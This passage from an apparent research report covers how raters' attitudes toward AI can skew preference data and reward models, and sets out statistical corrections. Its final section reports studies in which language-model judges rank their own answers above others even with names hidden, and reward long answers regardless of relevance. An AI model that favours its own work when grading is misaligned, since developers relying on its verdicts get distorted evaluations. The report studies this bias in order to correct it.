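Researchers can best avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones by writing down their predictions, and what would confirm them, before looking at the ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example from a related topic. They suspect that raters under prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. This would be a temporary state rather than a lasting attitude, but it could affect a reward model in the same way.

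They make five predictions. One is that raters' preference for such answers grows the longer they are exposed to distressing material. Another is that models trained on the resulting data are unusually comforting when a user is distressed, but not when a user asks a factual question. If the models were equally warm about everything, ordinary training for a friendly tone would be a better explanation.

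They also set thresholds for a pilot study of three versions of one language model. For measures that sort text into categories, automatic and human labels must agree with a kappa above 0.6, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Numerical measures must have an intraclass correlation above 0.7, and measures that fail are excluded from the later tests. The gap between responses to distressing and neutral prompts must differ between the versions by more than 0.3 standard deviations, and the difference must remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

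The paper is a research plan and does not report evidence of an effect. Even a successful pilot would show only that the measures can detect differences between models, not that strained raters caused those differences. Testing the prediction about exposure would require companies' private records.

A threshold of 0.3 standard deviations is also somewhat arbitrary. For deciding when a rater is inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using the smallest difference that would change the training signal, for example by reversing which of two answers ranks higher. This approach works well for attitudes too, because it bases the threshold on what the ratings are for.

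### Does the ranking change?

The auditor should check whether the ranking of the systems changes across plausible mixes of attitudes. To do this, the auditor replaces the feature in the model with the systems, which gives each system a score at neutral attitude and a slope showing how much that score rises with attitude. A population's predicted rating of a system is the neutral score plus the slope times the population's average attitude.

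Suppose the target population is the public, whose average attitude is uncertain. It might be slightly negative, at -0.25 standard deviations from neutral, or as favourable as that of the US crowdworkers surveyed by Stein and colleagues, at about +0.75. Three invented systems would score as follows:

| System | Slope | Average attitude -0.25 | Average attitude 0 | Average attitude +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
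| X | 0.12 | 5.17 | 5.20 | 5.29 |
| Y | 0.00 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Z | 0.08 | 4.88 | 4.90 | 4.96 |

System Z comes last in every column, so raters' attitudes don't affect the decision to drop it. But X overtakes Y once the average attitude passes 0.5, which is well within the plausible range. A project that used crowdworkers would rank X first, even though a neutral public would prefer Y.

The auditor also has to check that the reversal isn't noise. If the gap between X and Y has a standard error of 0.04, the probability that X is really ahead is about 77% at an average attitude of +0.75 and about 7% at neutral. The crowdworkers' preference for X is therefore weak evidence in itself, and the project shouldn't announce a winner without saying whose preferences it is reporting.

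Ranking the systems separately for sceptics and enthusiasts gives unstable results when the groups are small. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) warns that the differences it found between groups, one of which had only 58 people, may partly reflect their size. Petrova and colleagues instead used all of their data in one model and weighted the results to match census figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but Mistral's Magistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. An auditor could do the same with attitudes, although there are no census figures on attitudes to weight the results by.

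If the ranking stays the same across plausible mixes, the project can leave its ratings alone, even if g is statistically significant. If the ranking changes, the project has to decide whose preferences the ratings should reflect and adjust them to match. When sceptics and enthusiasts disagree on a question of fact, such as which system makes fewer errors, the project should instead go by the answer key.

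## Correcting preference data for raters' attitudes

When raters' attitudes toward AI change which system ranks first, a project team can act before the rating, during recruitment or after the ratings are in. Hiding a label or explaining what a system can do takes little effort and doesn't require knowing raters' attitudes, but it prevents only some effects. Statistical corrections can address more of them, but only if someone has measured the attitudes and decided whose preferences the ratings should represent. Nobody appears to have published a test of these remedies on attitudes toward AI in preference data, so most of the evidence comes from similar problems, such as differences in raters' politics or in the instructions they received.

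### Before the rating starts

If raters don't know which text came from an AI, or which company's model wrote it, their feelings about AI or the company have less chance to affect their ratings. Hiding names takes almost no effort and is probably more reliable than asking people to ignore a label, since asking readers to judge objective quality did not shrink the penalty for AI-written stories in experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans.

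Hiding names fails when the text reveals its origin. Raters can tell that a reply beginning "As an AI language model" came from an AI, and regular users may recognise a chatbot by its frequent bullet points. The project can cut such phrases, but then raters are judging text that no user will see. It can also ask some raters to guess each text's origin and check whether they do better than chance. In ordinary preference data, where raters know that both answers come from an AI, hiding names stops them from favouring a particular company but doesn't stop their attitudes toward AI from affecting how they rate answers that discuss AI.

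Instructions matter too, because "Which answer is better?" leaves a lot of room for raters' attitudes, while "Does the answer give the right dose?" leaves very little. But defining a quality doesn't make it checkable. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 1,095 people in the US and Germany definitions of five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, and asked them to rate chatbot answers on each. People who rated the same answer still disagreed about 85% of the time, counting any difference on a 5-point scale, and the rate was about the same for all five qualities. Separate questions did reveal conflicts that a single overall rating would hide. Of the answers that people rated as emotionally aware, 21% also got a rating of toxic. However, separate questions make rating sessions longer and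 create a temptation to drop qualities such as charm, which nobody can check.

Briefing raters on what a system can do addresses false beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues showed in a driving experiment that a short video can change people's choices. They recommend telling raters about known limits, such as a car's unusually limited turning radius. If a project collects preferences in rounds, they suggest showing raters the latest version of the system before each round. The researchers didn't test whether an accurate briefing leads to a better system, so neither recommendation has much direct evidence.

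It is also hard to know what to put in the briefing. Raters' choices affect what the system will do after training, which developers can't fully predict, and some raters may lack the expertise to understand a technical description. Under Dandekar and colleagues' theory, even an accurate account of the system's current failures could make raters too cautious, because training is about to improve the system.

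### Recruiting a balanced pool

A project can change which people it uses as raters, rather than how they judge. Ali and colleagues provide some evidence that the mix of raters affects the finished model. They trained separate copies of seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Training on liberals' ratings raised emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than training on conservatives' ratings did. Training on women's ratings improved toxicity scores by 3.4 points more than training on men's. A language model scored these results, though it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The researchers tried to balance their pool of raters by gender, politics, age, ethnicity and country, but not by attitude toward AI.

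Recruiting equal numbers of enthusiasts and sceptics could be expensive. Suppose that 80% of applicants are enthusiasts and the project wants 500 people from each group. It would have to survey 2,500 people to find 500 sceptics, or 6,250 if only 40% of them come back for the rating task. At £0.75 per survey, 6,250 surveys would cost about £4,700, excluding the cost of the ratings.

Selecting people by their answers also gives them a reason to lie. A project could avoid this by recruiting in places where attitudes are likely to differ, such as a translators' association and a programming forum, and using confidential surveys only to check the overall mix. It should count ratings as well as people, because if the 500 enthusiasts do 60 ratings each and the 500 sceptics give up after 15, enthusiasts will supply 80% of the data.

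### Giving some raters more weight

Survey researchers have long corrected unbalanced samples by counting some people more than others. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied the method to training data. Each rater's weight is her group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. For 1,000 raters, 80% of them enthusiasts, and a target population that is evenly split:

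| | Enthusiasts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 800 | 200 |
| Share of the pool | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of the target population | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Weighted number of raters | 500 | 500 |

In the earlier example of two answers, the unweighted pool chose A, the slightly worse one, with probability 0.520. With the weights, the enthusiasts' 0.550 and the sceptics' 0.401 count equally, so the figure becomes

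(500 × 0.550 + 500 × 0.401) / 1,000 = 0.476

which is the balanced pool's result, and B is ahead again.

To train a reward model on these data, the developer multiplies each record's penalty by the rater's weight, so a sceptic's choice has four times as much influence as an enthusiast's. Eckman and colleagues get the same effect by copying records, which here would mean keeping one copy of each enthusiast's choices and four of each sceptic's.

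The copies contain no new information, and the weights make the result less precise. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted raters that would be about as informative:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

So the correction shrinks the effective sample by 360 raters, which is usually worthwhile. If each of the 1,000 raters votes once, B wins only about 10% of the time without the weights and about 90% of the time with them, compared with 94% in a pool that is actually balanced. The loss grows as sceptics get scarcer. With only 20 sceptics in the pool, each would need a weight of 25, and the effective sample would fall to 78.

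Eckman and colleagues tested the method in a simulation using 3,000 tweets. Half the simulated population was more likely than average to find a tweet offensive, and half was less likely. They discarded half the ratings from the more easily offended group, then trained models to predict whether a tweet was offensive. The models' estimates of how many people would be offended became less accurate, and copying the remaining ratings from that group fixed this. But their yes-or-no classifications were about equally good with or without the correction, so a developer who checked only those might not have noticed a problem. For hate speech, a label that raters used much less often, the method clearly helped only on tweets that divided people fairly evenly.

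In the simulation, everyone's group was known, and the people in each group were just like those in the same group outside the pool. Neither is guaranteed in a real project. Sceptics who accept paid work from an AI company may be milder than other sceptics, and weighting them more heavily won't supply the missing views. Some may also hide their scepticism. If 50 of the 200 sceptics passed as enthusiasts, there would appear to be 850 enthusiasts and 150 sceptics, and each visible sceptic would get a weight of 3.33. Sceptics, including the hidden ones, would then have 53% of the influence instead of 50%, a fairly small error.

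A project has to weight raters' votes before combining them. If three enthusiasts and one sceptic rate an answer and the project stores only the majority verdict, no later weighting can recover the sceptic's opinion. Keeping minority opinions can make a large difference to training. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than models trained on majority votes.

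### Attitude as an input to the reward model

Weights build one target population into the reward model. A more flexible approach is to give the model each rater's attitude during training. The score for an answer then has two parts:

score = q + attitude × s

where q is what a rater with a neutral attitude would give the answer and s is how much the score rises with each point of attitude. The model learns to predict both from the text.

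In the two-answer example, A leads by 0.2 among enthusiasts (attitude +1) and trails by 0.4 among sceptics (attitude -1). A's lead in q is the midpoint of 0.2 and -0.4, which is -0.1. Its lead in s is half the distance between them, which is 0.3. A pool of 80% enthusiasts and 20% sceptics gives the same two figures as a balanced pool, but with more uncertainty about the sceptics.

When the developer uses the reward model to train a chatbot, no rater supplies an attitude, so the developer enters the target population's average attitude. For an evenly split population, the average is 0 and A's lead is -0.1, which puts B ahead. For a population with 80% enthusiasts, the average is 0.6 and A's lead is -0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.08, which puts A ahead. If the public's attitude changes, the developer can update this one number without collecting new ratings.

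Averaging scores can give a different result from counting votes. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally common types of reader judging summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers in a hurry | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers with a mild preference | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

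Medium summaries have the lowest average score. But if all three types of rater vote anonymously in pairwise comparisons, medium summaries win about 50.3% of the time against each rival and come first, although nobody likes them much. Shirali and colleagues show that the average score can't be worked out from anonymous choices, however many there are. Even a little information about the raters helps, such as which pairs of choices came from the same person, so projects should at least keep anonymous rater codes with their data.

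The average score isn't a perfect measure of what people want either. Bradley-Terry scores come from how consistently people choose, and a rater who chooses more consistently may not care more about the outcome.

A project could also train one reward model for enthusiasts and another for sceptics, then average their scores. This lets the groups differ in any way, while the formula above allows only a straight-line effect of attitude. But the project would have to train and store two models, and in the 80/20 pool the sceptics' model would have only a quarter as much data as the enthusiasts'.

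All these models need raters with different attitudes to have judged similar material. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested what can happen when they haven't. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, mostly on different kinds of prompt. They added simulated judgments to vary how often the rater's objective matched the type of prompt, and gave their reward models the objective as an input. When objective and prompt type always matched in training, every model got fewer than 55% of the mismatched cases right, little better than chance. Including more mismatched cases in training improved the results. A design that kept the analysis of the text separate from the rater's objective also helped, but it couldn't make up for a complete lack of mismatched cases.

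Attitudes could cause the same problem wherever raters write their own prompts. If enthusiasts mostly ask for help building apps and sceptics mostly ask about job losses, the data don't show how a sceptic would judge an answer about apps. Assigning prompts to raters at random solves this, although people may judge answers to other people's questions less carefully.

Features of the answers can also be correlated with each other. In another of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments, truthfulness and following instructions had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data. The reward model was right about 68% of the time on similar data, but only about 60% of the time on data where the correlation was negative. If confident answers in a preference dataset are nearly always correct, a developer can't easily tell whether enthusiasts are rewarding the confidence or the correctness.

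### When nobody has measured attitudes

A project without attitude scores can still look for answers that divide its raters. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a method for this called distributional preference learning. It gives each answer a range of possible scores, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, where an ordinary reward model gives only one score. The probability of choosing A becomes

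P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A - μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability using the normal curve. If an answer divides people, its σ is large, which pulls the probability toward one half. Comparing the spread of the means with the average σ² then shows how much of the variation in scores the text explains.

They tried this on the same Anthropic dataset, without telling the model which instructions each rater had followed. The text explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two, a drop that revealed the mixture of instructions. They also tried scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, to penalise answers that one group of raters would strongly dislike. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard model preferred the harmful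 answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best version of this method, which was slightly less accurate about helpfulness.

The method could show that raters disagree about an upbeat remark about AI, but not which raters like it or why. The mean score would still reflect the pool's 80/20 split. Scoring every divisive answer near the bottom of its range might also train a chatbot to avoid saying anything interesting about AI.

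Later work models individual raters. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts with one reward model for everyone and adds a correction for each rater:

rater's score = slope × reward + offset

A harsh rater has a low offset, and a rater who uses only part of the scale has a small slope. These estimates are unreliable when a rater has given few ratings, so Raj moves them toward the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is how much raters really vary and V is the uncertainty in that estimate. If τ² and V are equal, the weight is one half, and a rater who seems 10 points harsher than average is treated as 5 points harsher.

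On PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated from 0 to 100, the method cut the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.5 points to 23.3. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which capture ordinary leniency. The method needed at least five ratings per person to be worthwhile, and it made predictions worse for 28% of raters. It pulls estimates for people with few ratings furthest toward the average, so if sceptics tend to leave early, it will partly erase whatever is distinctive about them.

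The method leaves the rater's predicted order of any two answers unchanged, as long as the slope is positive. It can therefore correct an attitude that raises or lowers all of someone's scores, but not one that favours upbeat answers over gloomy ones. In pairwise data the first kind of effect cancels out anyway, so the method leaves the more harmful kind uncorrected. Correcting an effect tied to one feature of the answers, such as tone, would require a separate slope for that feature and many more ratings per person.

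*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses raters' stated reasons to keep a reward model from relying on incidental features. The method still worked when 75% of the reasons were missing. It would help correct for raters' attitudes only if they gave their real reasons. Wu's experiment suggests that they often might not, since people in it readily justified choices they hadn't made.

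None of these methods from 2025 and 2026 used raters' attitudes toward AI. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used raters' objectives, while Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained the differences between raters. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in offsets. A search found no reward model that took a measure of attitude toward AI as an input. The obstacle seems to be a lack of data on attitudes, since a model that takes a rater's objective as an input could take an attitude score as easily.

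Whichever correction a project uses, it needs to test the result on ratings from people outside the original pool. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that checking for agreement within the pool doesn't remove a bias the raters share. A small test panel with the right mix of attitudes is enough, and costs much less than collecting all the training data again.

### What a correction can get wrong

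Correcting for attitudes may erase views that people are entitled to hold. Suppose half the public wants a chatbot to keep reminding them that it is a machine, and the other half dislikes the reminders just as strongly. The average effect on the score would be zero, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody cares. A project can reduce the problem by keeping the scores for enthusiasts and sceptics alongside the average, and by letting users choose how often they see the reminder. It would be a mistake to extend that choice to facts, because a chatbot that adapted its factual claims to each user's attitude might reassure enthusiasts about the risks of AI and alarm sceptics.

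A company may also decide that its sceptics are biased and stop hiring them, which could weaken its error checking. At the rates in the emissions experiment, an evenly split team that dropped its sceptics would miss about 35 more of every 1,000 wrong figures, though it would also raise slightly fewer false alarms. Beck and colleagues recommend recruiting a diverse group of evaluators and measuring their attitudes.

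On questions of fact, weighting raters by their accuracy on items with known answers makes more sense than weighting them by their attitudes. An enthusiast and a sceptic who are equally accurate then get equal weight, and raters gain nothing by misreporting their attitudes.

The hardest objection concerns the choice of target population. The calculations above used a 50/50 split because it was convenient. In the two-answer example, A leads whenever more than two thirds of the target population are enthusiasts. If 85% of a chatbot's users like AI but only 55% of the public does, A leads among users but not among the public. Translators who never use the product but lose work to it might prefer B by a wide margin. Shirali and colleagues argue for giving everyone equal weight unless there is a strong reason not to. That seems right, but it still leaves open which of these groups to include in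 "everyone".

Statistical methods can't determine the right target population, so whoever chooses it should say openly that the choice is a judgement. A product's users are a reasonable target for rating its tone, but the public is a better one for rating what it says about AI's effects on society, since people who avoid chatbots will live with those effects too. The project should name its target population before looking at the results. Otherwise a company could try several populations and report the one that ranks its own model first.

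### Replacing people with model judges

Developers could avoid human attitudes by using language models as raters. This is already common because a model can compare thousands of answers overnight. Models don't have attitudes in the sense used here, but their ratings can still shift for reasons unrelated to quality.

Labels can change a model's ratings much as they change a person's. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote ten short blog posts and then judged all 30 with no labels, true labels or false ones. Text labelled "Claude" tended to do better and text labelled "Gemini" worse, whichever model had written it. As a judge, Claude chose its own posts as the best 60% of the time with true labels and 18% of the time when they were labelled "Gemini".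 Scores for particular qualities, such as coherence, moved by at most 12 points out of 100. Thirty posts is a small sample and the models date from 2025, but shifts of this size are a good reason to hide names from model judges.

Hiding names doesn't stop models from favouring their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors and then rank one another's answers with the names hidden. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

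Revealing the names reduced the average gap by only about 0.09 places. This small change is surprising given the blog experiment, though Saraf and colleagues got their largest shifts from false names, whereas Ansari and colleagues showed true ones. Removing the list of grading criteria also hardly changed the gap, leaving it at 1.26 places. The models may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning, which would remain even with hidden names and a better rating form.

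Models' preference for their own answers can change a ranking even with a large panel of judges. Averaged over all eight judges, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (average ranks of 4.30 and 4.39). Sonnet moves ahead when each model's ranking of its own answers is left out (about 4.47, against 4.67 for Sol). Any project with more than one model judge can make this correction at no extra cost, but it won't remove favouritism between models from the same company.

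Model judges may also lean toward AI in general. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which judges tended to prefer AI-written clinical answers to human ones, mainly because of their length and wording. Long answers still scored well when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Replacing human raters who are enthusiastic about AI with such a judge would exchange one lean toward AI for another. Using the same judge for every comparison could make the lean worse, because there would be no sceptics to disagree with it.

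A model judge trained on human preferences can also inherit the attitudes of the people who supplied them. To check for this, a project would have to compare the judge's verdicts with those of people whose attitudes have been measured. Ansari and colleagues had not yet finished the comparison with doctors' own ratings, so their results show how much the models disagree with one another, but not which of them a doctor should trust.
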